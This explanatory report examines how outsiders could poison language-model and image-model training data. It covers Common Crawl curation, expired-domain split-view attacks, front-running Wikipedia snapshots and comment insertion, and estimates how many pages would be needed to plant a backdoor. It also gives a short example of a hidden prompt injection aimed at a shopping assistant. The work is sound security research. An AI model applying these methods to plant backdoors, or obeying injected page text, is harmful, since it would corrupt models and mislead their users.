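# Poisoning AI Training Data Through Predictable Public Sources

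## How public web content becomes training data

Data poisoning means placing crafted examples in a machine-learning system's training data to change what the system learns. Most earlier research studied the effects of poisoned data inside a dataset and assumed that an attacker could get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined that assumption. Whether attackers can insert data matters a great deal for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because much of their training text comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a corpus, the collection of documents on which its developer trains it. The biggest corpora hold more than ten trillion tokens, far too many for any developer to check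 by hand.

### The route of a single page

Before a web page can influence a model, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) has to visit it. Many developers run their own crawlers, but the best-documented route is through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected a free public archive of the web since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and its August 2026 release held 2.14 billion pages. Its crawler prioritizes addresses near the densely linked core of the web. It seldom copies a whole site, and the archive generally holds a random selection of a site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A site owner can keep the crawler out with a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go. Common Crawl does not alter a page after archiving it, so later corrections on the website don't change the archived copy.

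Developers then select, filter, deduplicate, weight and rewrite the data before training, a process called curation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest descriptions of it. The paper presents a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released with all the data and code behind them. The laboratory began with 104 Common Crawl releases reaching to the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and a language classifier kept only English pages. These filters removed about 85 percent of the documents.

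The team then deduplicated the documents, deleting exact copies first, then near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and finally long strings that recurred across the remaining text. This step removed three quarters of the documents, though a bicycle page with original text would have passed.

The team then used automatic classifiers to sort what was left into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and decided how much of each group to use. To find good proportions, it trained many very small models on different mixtures and compared the results. In one example the team gives, it discards the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. This step might therefore remove the bicycle page or repeat it seven times. The quality score measures how closely a page resembles text the team had picked as good, not whether its repair advice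 is correct.

| Step | Who controls it | Web documents left in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Site owner, and anyone the owner allows to post | – |
| Crawling | Common Crawl, within the site owner's robots.txt | 252.6 billion |
| Extraction, rule-based and language filtering | Developer | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | Developer | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | Developer | 3.15 billion |
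| Pretraining and post-training | Developer | – |

About one crawled document in eighty reached the final mix, and the early filters removed most of the rest. A page with original text has better odds, roughly one in twenty, because deduplication doesn't remove it. The filters kept about 15 percent of documents, and the final selection kept about a third. The one-in-twenty estimate averages over spam and good articles, and it assumes that original pages pass both steps at the same rate as other pages.

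Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from web pages collected by Common Crawl. Academic papers, computer code and mathematical pages made up nearly all of the rest, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected material. This material included question-and-answer sets that a model had written from Wikipedia and Reddit, so web text could reappear in a different form. Post-training then turned the pretrained model into an assistant through instruction tuning on worked answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. By that point the bicycle page is months or years old, and its author has had no control over the process since publishing it.

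### Why outsiders can guess the sources

Some datasets list web addresses instead of including the content. LAION-5B, a widely used dataset for training image models, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. Publishers of such datasets leave out the images because of storage, privacy or copyright concerns, so each user downloads their own copies. Carlini and colleagues observed that anyone who reads the list knows which addresses future users will fetch, including those on expired domains that are now for sale.

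Text corpora are harder to target precisely, but their makers often publish how they built them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that the teams behind Olmo and the open corpora DCLM and FineWeb name their sources and release their filtering tools. An attacker can study those tools in advance. Researchers also need this openness to measure the risk, so withholding the information would hurt defenders too.

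A single web source can reach many models because developers reuse the same data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. Developers also build new corpora from existing ones. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) takes its general text mainly from open collections, including DCLM, the Olmo project's earlier Dolma corpus, and a filtered version of FineWeb. Public corpora tend to be derived from web crawls and overlap substantially, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), whose method treats agreement between them as a sign of quality. A document that passes one team's filters therefore has a fair chance of appearing in several corpora.

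Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, offers a complete copy of its public wikis every month. Each copy is a snapshot, which does not change when the wikis do, and developers can still be using it years later. Ettinger and colleagues trained models released in late 2025 on a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, which would still have contained an error that editors fixed that April. Large companies can get more recent copies. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among its commercial partners and describes a downloadable copy that is updated every hour. An outsider would find it much harder to guess which hour's copy a company used for training, if it used one at all.

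### What closed developers disclose

The developers of the leading commercial models do not release their corpora, but European law now requires them to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers should list all large public datasets they used. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, a dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data for a given medium, such as text. Developers should also list the top 10 percent of the domain names they scraped, by volume of data, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

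In practice, the summaries are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot, and reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. It describes the sites crawled only by category, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl and a crawler, ClaudeBot, as well as datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can share code or data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no public dataset.

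These three are typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in August 2026 and thought that 20 more were missing. The group complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers who mention Common Crawl omit the version and that none lists the websites it crawls. An outsider can thus be fairly confident that public web pages feed the leading models, but much less confident about which pages are used, how they are filtered and how heavily they are weighted. The missing version numbers may hinder auditors more than attackers, because about a dozen crawls could pick up an attacker's page if it stays online for a year, whereas an auditor needs to know exactly which crawls the developer used.

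### The attacker

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can publish or edit public content but cannot see or change the training system. Graf and colleagues assume the attacker can do what an ordinary web user and publisher can, and can also run publicly released filtering tools. The attacker has no access to the developer's code, data or model and does not know which pages a crawler will take. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with relatively little skill or money, who can change the content at a few addresses and knows only what the dataset's publisher has made public.

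An employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, is in a far stronger position than an outsider because they can add poisoned documents directly to the corpus, choose how many to add and confirm that they are there. Researchers who run training experiments usually give themselves the same control because they want to measure the effect of a given number of poisoned documents. Their results are little evidence of whether an outsider could get that many into the corpus.

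Poisoning a customer's fine-tuning data is a separate kind of attack. Many companies take a finished model and train it a little further on their own material, such as a few thousand past conversations with customers. Someone who adds bad examples to that set affects only that company's version of the model, but a handful of examples may be a noticeable share of the data. The distinction is not strict, because an outsider can also upload a whole dataset to a sharing platform and hope that a developer uses it for post-training.

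An outsider may have one of three aims:

- General degradation makes a model worse at a broad range of tasks. A flood of pages with scrambled recipes might leave a model poor at writing any recipe.
- A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. A model might answer gardening questions normally but switch to verse whenever a question contains a certain invented plant name.
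- A belief shift changes what a model asserts or prefers on a subject, with no trigger needed. A model might tell everyone who asks that an imaginary village invented the pancake.

Graf and colleagues instead classify attackers by target, separating those who want to reach a model's users from those who want to degrade the model. They count nonsense in response to chosen phrases as degradation, but under the definitions used here it is a backdoor. Routine tests should detect general degradation, but they can miss a backdoor if none of them includes the trigger. Anyone who asks the relevant question and knows the right answer can detect a belief shift.

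### Training, retrieval and prompt injection

Chatbots also use web content without training on it, through retrieval, which means fetching pages while answering a question. Someone who gets a false page to rank high in search results can make a chatbot repeat the falsehood the same day, but the effect should fade once the page is gone. Poisoned training data takes effect months later, when a new model comes out, and the effect persists even when the chatbot's web access is off. According to Google's summary, the control it offers web publishers covers training and "grounding", its term for retrieval, as separate uses of their pages.

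Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read as input, in the hope that the model follows them. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling a shopping assistant to recommend a certain kettle. The line affects the assistant only while it is in the input. Site owners also provide llms.txt files for language models to read. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. A file with an injection may steer an assistant that opens it, and it may also end up in a model's training data.

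A chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A tester first has to rule out retrieval, and even then the model may have learned the claim from people who sincerely believed it.

### Counting the poison

Poisoning studies report the dose in two ways. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the corpus, and the poison rate is their share of it, by tokens unless stated otherwise. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents of 600 tokens each reach Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. The poison count is 1,000, and the poison rate is 600,000 divided by 5.93 trillion, or about 0.00001 percent, which is one token in ten million. In a corpus ten times the size, the count would be the same and the rate a tenth as high. Larger corpora therefore protect their owners only if an attack's success depends on the rate rather than the count. Repetition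 complicates the distinction slightly, because a developer who repeats those documents seven times trains the model on 4.2 million poisoned tokens from the same 1,000 documents.

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If testers put the trigger into 200 prompts and the model shows the behaviour on 150, the rate is 75 percent. Measuring a belief shift also requires comparing the poisoned model with a clean one, which may already favour the attacker's answer half the time. In that case, a poisoned model that favours the answer 60 percent of the time has shifted by ten percentage points.

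### The chain an attack must complete

An outsider's attack succeeds only if several things happen in turn. The first is entry: the text has to get onto a public page that a crawler fetches. Then it must survive curation. Graf and colleagues combine these two conditions in a single inclusion probability, the chance that content placed on a web page ends up in the final corpus:

P(inclusion) = P(the page accepts the text) × P(crawling and extraction capture it) × P(the filters keep it)

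Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If each page has probability *p* of inclusion, an attacker who wants *n* documents in the corpus needs about *n*/*p* pages. In training experiments, 250 documents have been enough to create a backdoor. At the one-in-twenty survival rate estimated above for original pages in Olmo 3, getting that many through would take about 5,000 pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

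The documents must also change the model's behaviour, which depends on how many there are, how they are worded and how much other text in the corpus contradicts them. The change must then survive the developer's further training, which may remove the planted behaviour even if the developer never knew about it. Finally, the model must be used in the intended situation. A backdoor stays dormant until someone puts the trigger into the model's input, and the invented history of the pancake misleads only people who ask about pancakes and get an answer from the model's training rather than from a page it has just looked up.

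## Measured access through expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

An outsider who wants to poison a model must first get content into its training set. Carlini and colleagues measured how hard that is for ten image datasets and for Wikipedia, without poisoning any of them. They released the study in 2023 and presented a revised version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

The study introduced two attacks. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes content after a dataset's maker has looked at it but before a user downloads it. In front-running, an attacker edits a page just before someone makes a permanent copy, so the copy keeps the edit even if someone corrects the page minutes later.

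### Expired domains

People rent domain names. Suppose an image dataset lists the address of a photo on a cycling club's website, with the caption "red bicycle against a wall". If the club stops paying for its domain, anyone can register the name. The dataset still lists the old address, so the next person to download the dataset will request the photo from the new owner, who can send any image. The new owner can't change the caption or add entries to the list, but they don't need to know when someone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase will request the photo from them.

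Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains they could buy in three datasets of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They counted a domain as expired only if four lookups from data centres in different places failed, two in May 2022 and two in August, and as buyable only if a registrar was selling it directly. This excluded names that speculators already held, which are often slow and expensive to buy.

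| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
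| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of any of these datasets for under $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. In earlier experiments, 0.01 percent of the data was often enough to plant errors in image models, although in some of them the attacker could also write the captions.

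Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images, or about 750,000, for less than $1,000. The makers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, so some of the first domains they visited had lapsed before its release. Three more datasets appeared after the first version of the study, and at least 0.01 percent of each could be bought for $1,000.

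Most text corpora for language models are less exposed to this attack because they include the text itself. Someone who buys the cycling club's domain can affect only later crawls.

### Who was still downloading

The attack works only on people who download a dataset after the domain has changed owners. Some of these datasets were years old, and researchers might have been sharing existing copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each one, the three with the most images and three at random. For a year from August 2022, it ran a server that recorded every request.

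About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. The team therefore counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90 percent of a dataset's images on the team's six domains, including at least one image from each domain. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in that dataset. The team counted more than 800 downloads over six months. LAION-400M had at least ten a month and CC-3M at least 29. Conceptual 12M had more than 33, according to slides from a talk by Carlini and colleagues.

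The order of the requests supports this reading. The Conceptual 12M list is in random order, yet many visitors requested the team's images in exactly that order, some over a few hours and others over several weeks. A visitor without the list would have had no reason to request them in that order.

The true number of downloads is probably higher. The team assumed that each downloader used one internet address, so it would have missed a company that split the job among many machines. It also missed people who downloaded only part of a dataset, which is common with the billion-image collections because researchers build smaller datasets from them. The logs don't show who the downloaders were or whether they trained a model on the images. Nobody received a replacement image, because the server answered every image request with a "not found" error.

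### The effect on an image model

To see what a real attacker might have achieved, the team replaced images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and can then label a new picture by finding the description that fits it best.

The first test examined whether an attacker could make the model mislabel a chosen picture, for example as "apple". The attacker cannot write captions, but can buy domains whose images already have captions that mention apples, and serve the chosen picture in place of those images. The team tried this with ten labels, replacing 1,000 images for each, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The model gave the picture the intended label in 60 percent of cases.

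The second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The filter uses a CLIP model to recognize sexual and other unsafe images. For each of ten harmless pictures, the team again replaced 1,000 images, this time choosing ones whose captions the dataset's makers had marked as unsafe. The filter then wrongly flagged the harmless pictures in more than 90 percent of cases according to the main text, or in 90 percent according to the appendix.

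A thousand images is a small fraction of the 41,000 that $60 would have bought, but the cheapest images rarely have the right captions, so the team budgeted $1,000 for each test. Earlier attacks on similar models used datasets of three million images and assumed the attacker could choose the captions. The new result shows that an attack can work without either condition.

The test was still small, because the team trained only one model, with all twenty attacks in the data at once, to save computing costs. A success rate based on ten targets could easily have come out much higher or lower in another run. Each attack affected how the model treated one chosen picture, which is a much narrower change than making it worse at recognizing apples. The experiment also offers little guidance on how many documents it would take to change a language model.

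### The search for real attacks

Because the method was cheap and had been available for years, the team also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release.

For CC-3M, the team had the original images for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern when the team looked for visible changes to the images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to an image file, added two more domains. Both belonged to their original owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse and had saved the images in a different format.

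LAION-400M was harder to check because the team no longer had the original files, only numerical summaries of what each image showed. The team compared these summaries with its own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed at least slightly, and about three quarters of the domains had at least one changed image. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

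These results make it unlikely that anyone carried out a large, crude attack on either dataset before late 2022, but they are weaker evidence against a small one. A thousand replaced images would be hard to find among 183 million changed ones, and the team inspected only a small fraction of the four million domains. It did not report a similar search of the other eight datasets.

### Edits that outlive their reversal

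Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. But Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site for training data, and offers them snapshots instead. Carlini and colleagues write in their slides that these snapshots "turn temporary vandalism into a permanent part of the record".

A vandal who ignores the timing of Wikipedia snapshots will rarely get a false sentence into one. If the sentence stays up for five minutes and Wikimedia copies the article once a month, the chance that the copy includes it is about one in 8,600. The chance is much better for someone who can roughly predict when Wikimedia will copy the article, which the team found was possible in 2022.

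Even then, the attacker faces a trade-off. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to revert it. For a single edit to a single article:

P(edit is in the snapshot) = P(edit comes before the copying) × P(nobody reverts it before the copying)

An earlier edit is more likely to be made before Wikipedia's page is copied, but less likely to survive until then. To estimate the chance of survival, Carlini and colleagues analysed 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, and identified reversions from editors' comments. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour, and a tenth took more than a day. An attacker who knew exactly when a page would be copied could therefore expect at least half of such edits to be included. The team could not predict the time that accurately, but estimated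 that an attacker could usually predict it to within about an hour.

Averaging over all articles, the team estimated that 6.5 percent of edits would end up in the snapshot. The study's claim that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia therefore describes the expected result of making one well-timed edit to every article. The estimate was deliberately cautious. When the team was unsure exactly when Wikimedia had copied an article, it assumed the earliest possible time when judging whether an edit was too late, and the latest possible time when judging whether an editor would have reverted it.

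The researchers did not expect anyone to reach 6.5 percent in practice. Wikipedia limits how fast a user can edit and blocks the internet addresses of vandals, so anyone trying to change millions of articles in a day would be stopped. The researchers had also chosen the best timing with hindsight, although they thought an attacker could get close by studying more past snapshots. But the estimate is based on only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a particular article could try again after a reversion. For an attack on a few dozen articles, the success rate per edit is more useful, and the limits on mass editing matter much less.

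The estimate could be too low for some attacks because the reversion data include only edits that somebody reverted. A believable falsehood in an obscure article may go unnoticed for months, and it would then enter the next snapshot without special timing.

### Wikipedia in other languages

The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of them had a higher estimated success rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95 percent to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when Wikimedia will copy a given article. Some larger Wikipedias, including Spanish and Italian, had rates close to that of English.

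These figures are rougher than the English one because the researchers were not active contributors to any of these Wikipedias and compiled lists of words that editors seemed to use for reversions. Some of the lowest rates may also reflect the method more than the risk. Where people edit rarely, as on the Slovak and Slovenian Wikipedias, it is harder to work out afterwards when an article was copied, and the researchers' cautious assumptions then give a very low figure. They again thought rate limits and blocks would prevent anyone from reaching the higher rates.

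Even so, differences between languages matter because Wikipedia often makes up a larger share of the training data in languages other than English. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, learned entirely from Wikipedia in 104 languages. By contrast, Wikipedia was a tiny part of the pretraining data for Olmo 3. There might therefore be less other text in the same language to offset a false sentence in a small Wikipedia.

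### What watching without interfering can show

Apart from the test on its own copy of LAION-400M, the team changed nothing that anyone might train on. It never edited Wikipedia, because it considered test vandalism unethical. For the image datasets, this leaves little doubt about access, since the team owned the domains, received the requests, and had only to send a different picture.

The evidence for Wikipedia is less direct. The 6.5 percent figure is an estimate based on predicted copying times and the history of other people's edits, and nobody has checked it by placing edits and looking for them in a snapshot. Editors might spot a coordinated campaign faster than ordinary vandalism, or they might miss subtle changes.

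Poisoned content that gets into a snapshot or a download may still be removed before it reaches a model. Graf and colleagues point out that the study did not follow poisoned text through extraction and quality filtering. Wikipedia articles probably pass quality filters well because developers often treat resemblance to Wikipedia as a sign of quality. Image datasets can also be filtered further, and a developer who rechecks whether each picture matches its caption might remove some of the replacement images.

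The conference's reviewers also objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and therefore reveals no fundamental flaw in established security. That protection is a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a downloader check whether a file has changed. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked it. They argued that many common attacks on software also succeed because people don't use well-known remedies. This seems a fair answer if the question is what outsiders can do in practice. The reviewers' point matters more for how long the weakness will last, and six of the ten datasets have since added hashes.

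### What has changed by 2026

Security agencies now warn about both attacks. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that train or use AI systems. It covers split-view poisoning and front-running by name, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

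The nonprofit LAION (2024) replaced LAION-5B, the largest image dataset in the study, with Re-LAION-5B after removing links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The new version is still a list of links and captions, but LAION now uses a form to ask users for their contact details before they download it. In mid-2026, LAION's download page for one English-language part of the list showed 4,269 downloads in a month. These were downloads of the list, and some users may never have fetched an image. Since the list is an update of one from 2022, more of its domains have probably expired by now.

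In January 2026, Wikimedia cut Wikipedia's snapshots from two a month to one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). An attacker now has half as many chances a year to poison a snapshot, though each snapshot stays the latest one for longer.

Wikimedia also introduced a new system for producing the files. It draws on an internal table of every page's current text, which Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The timing measurements from 2022 don't apply to this system, so the success rate could now be higher or lower than 6.5 percent. However, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the engineers are keeping the old system's file of articles without discussion pages, which is a natural choice for anyone who wants encyclopedia text.

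Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the checksums, a kind of hash, that come with the new files. Users can use them to check that a file arrived intact, but not that its contents are true, because Wikimedia calculates the checksum after any vandalism is already in the file. When the engineers announced the schedule change, they mentioned neither a waiting period for corrections nor a random copying order, the two remedies the study had proposed to Wikimedia.

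Developers can also avoid the public snapshots by using Wikimedia Enterprise, which offers single articles on request and a live stream of every change, as well as bulk copies. The stream delivers vandalism almost at once, but it also delivers the correction, so a false sentence would remain only if the developer stopped updating its copy before the correction arrived.

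## How much comment text on ordinary websites reaches a training set

Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots give an attacker a known target. But most of a language model's training text comes from ordinary websites, and an outsider can't know which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife analysis, released in July 2026, therefore estimates the chance that text posted on a randomly chosen page ends up in a training corpus. They focused on reader comments, such as those under blog posts, because strangers can add them to pages they don't own.

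### From a random page to the corpus

HalfLife puts a number on each of the three factors in the inclusion probability: whether a page accepts the text, whether the text is captured, and whether the filters keep it. For the first factor, the team looked for comments on 181,857 sampled pages and found them on 3.4 percent. It then inserted comments of its own into copies of web pages and ran the copies through the open pipeline behind Olmo 3. The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those also got past the filters:

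0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 random pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extractor keeps the inserted comment | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| Filters keep the page | 5.5% | about 134 |

The last factor combines the rule-based filters, deduplication and quality selection. All three apply to the page as a whole, so a comment is usually kept or removed along with the post above it. The 5.5 percent is close to the one-in-twenty survival rate estimated earlier for original pages in Olmo 3.

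Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived. The survival rate did not rise significantly, as would be expected if survival depends mainly on the host page rather than the comment's wording.

Deduplication also affects pages that change between crawls. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies. A version with a new comment can therefore replace an older, clean copy of the page, but a comment that a moderator deletes before the last crawl should drop out.

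### The comparison with Wikipedia

Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the pool from which the Olmo team drew its pretraining mix, or 0.067 percent. That is a share of the documents left after filtering and deduplication, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.13 percent for comments, which is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the pool. As a share of the 252.6 billion documents the team started with, Wikipedia's figure would be about 0.003 percent. But that total counts a page again each time Common Crawl revisited it, so the actual gap between the two sources is smaller than the gap between 0.003 and 0.13 percent.

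Comments could thus reach far more documents than Wikipedia supplies, but only if someone posted on every page that accepts them. Each comment would also add little text. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average Wikipedia or Wikibooks document in the pool has about 550 tokens.

For an attacker with limited time, the odds per attempt matter more. A comment on a page that accepts it has about a 4 percent chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055), compared with 6.5 percent for a well-timed Wikipedia edit before any filtering.

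### How many pages an attacker would need

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to reach about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. That is fewer than one in 11,000 of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release. The attacker could skip the pages without comments, which are most of them, and post only about 6,300 comments, which spammers with automated tools could plausibly manage.

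However, 250 comments would probably not have the same effect as 250 documents. Souly and colleagues used documents averaging 1,680 tokens. Each began with a short passage of ordinary text, and the attacker supplied the rest, which was usually most of the document. A 50-token comment is about a thirtieth of that length and appears on a page about some other subject. The average web document in Olmo 3's pool has about 840 tokens, so the comment would make up roughly 6 percent of it.

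The behaviour planted in the experiment was also poorly suited to comments. The models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, and each example they learned from contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. That much text would not fit in a 37-word comment, and a shorter example might teach the behaviour less well.

If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need far more comments. The 250 documents held 420,000 poisoned tokens. Matching that would take 8,400 included comments, which means reaching more than 6 million pages and posting over 200,000 comments. The experiments don't show which measure applies to short fragments, so the 190,000 pages are best read as a lower estimate for this kind of backdoor.

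Graf and colleagues trained models on text in the style of comments, which shifted the models' preferences between brands. The lowest poison rate they tried was 0.001 percent of tokens. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, that would be more than a million comments of average length.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

Common Crawl captures few advertisements, which might otherwise be an easier way to insert text, because anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that about 93 percent were empty placeholders. They found some image banners but no text advertisements. A page usually contains only a short piece of code that starts an auction when a visitor's browser opens the page, and the winning advertisement loads afterwards. Common Crawl saves the page without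 running that code.

Some crawlers run a page's code, as a browser does, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser and waited for the slots to fill. This time 76 percent held an advertisement inside a separate frame, a page within the page whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding site for security. Another 5.6 percent held readable text, none of it written by advertisers. Two thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions for unsold slots, and the rest was stray code.

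In the formula's terms, many pages accept advertisements, but the chance of capturing advertisement text is close to zero. The finding covers only advertising that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves, which can be ordinary text on the page. An attacker could buy those too, but would have to persuade or deceive each publisher.

### Different software keeps different pages

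HalfLife measured one pipeline, but developers choose their own extractors, which treat comments differently. The documentation of Resiliparse, the extractor used for Olmo 3, lists a setting that treats comment sections as part of the main content. Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb, includes comments unless the user turns them off. Changing a single option would therefore change the 71.9 percent figure.

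The extractor also affects which pages survive the later filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to the output of three extractors. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39 percent survived with more than one. An attacker's page might therefore enter one corpus but not another, even if both developers used the same filters. Li and colleagues recommend combining the extractors' results, which gave them up to 71 percent more text with similar model performance. Doing this would probably also admit more poisoned pages.

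Filters differ even more. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and an older corpus, C4, and measured how much of various kinds of text each would keep, including text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent writing with deliberate errors.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
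| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three pipelines at a higher rate than real web pages, largely because these pipelines keep English text and only 28.1 percent of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the surviving pages were English, the poisoned text passed less often than ordinary English pages, about 31 percent of which passed FineWeb's filters and 54 percent C4's.

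This is not very reassuring, because the filters weren't detecting the errors. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule about how many words must contain a letter, and the same rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied the layout of some generated pages, one small format change cut the share that survived FineWeb's filters from 92 to 16 percent. A comment on an established blog automatically gets the blog's format.

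The share of unfiltered pages that survived varied by a factor of about 75 depending on the pipeline. The share of comments that survive would probably vary with it, so the 5.5 percent figure, and the 190,000 pages that depend on it, could be many times too high or too low for another developer.

One result suggests that a rebuilt pipeline can predict what a real one keeps. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline kept 3.0 percent of archived pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. One of the crawls behind FineWeb held 34 such pages, so about one should have reached the released corpus, and a search found one. One page is weak evidence, but HalfLife has no comparable check.

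### What a simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues tested comment posting on their own copies of WordPress rather than on real websites, where it could have harmed users or the sites. WordPress is the publishing software used by 85 percent of the pages with comments in a larger sample. With its default settings, it accepted automated comments from visitors who had not logged in, and the comments appeared in the extracted text.

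Real sites are often better defended. Of the 372,883 pages with comments in the larger sample, only 23 percent had a form that visitors could use without an account. Even an open form may have a spam filter or a moderator behind it, and the page a crawler saves may show no sign of either. The team acknowledges that it may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use.

The 71.9 percent is also the extraction rate for pages that already contain the comment. On the live web, a crawler would first have to visit the page after the comment appeared and before anyone deleted it. Common Crawl seldom copies a whole site, so some comments would never reach the archive. An attacker would therefore need more than 6,300 comments, perhaps far more.

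The estimate is hardest to apply to the leading commercial models. Companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what those crawlers fetch or store, as Zhang and colleagues note. A company's crawler might help the attacker by visiting popular sites more often than Common Crawl does or by running the code that loads some comment sections, but it might also skip blogs altogether.

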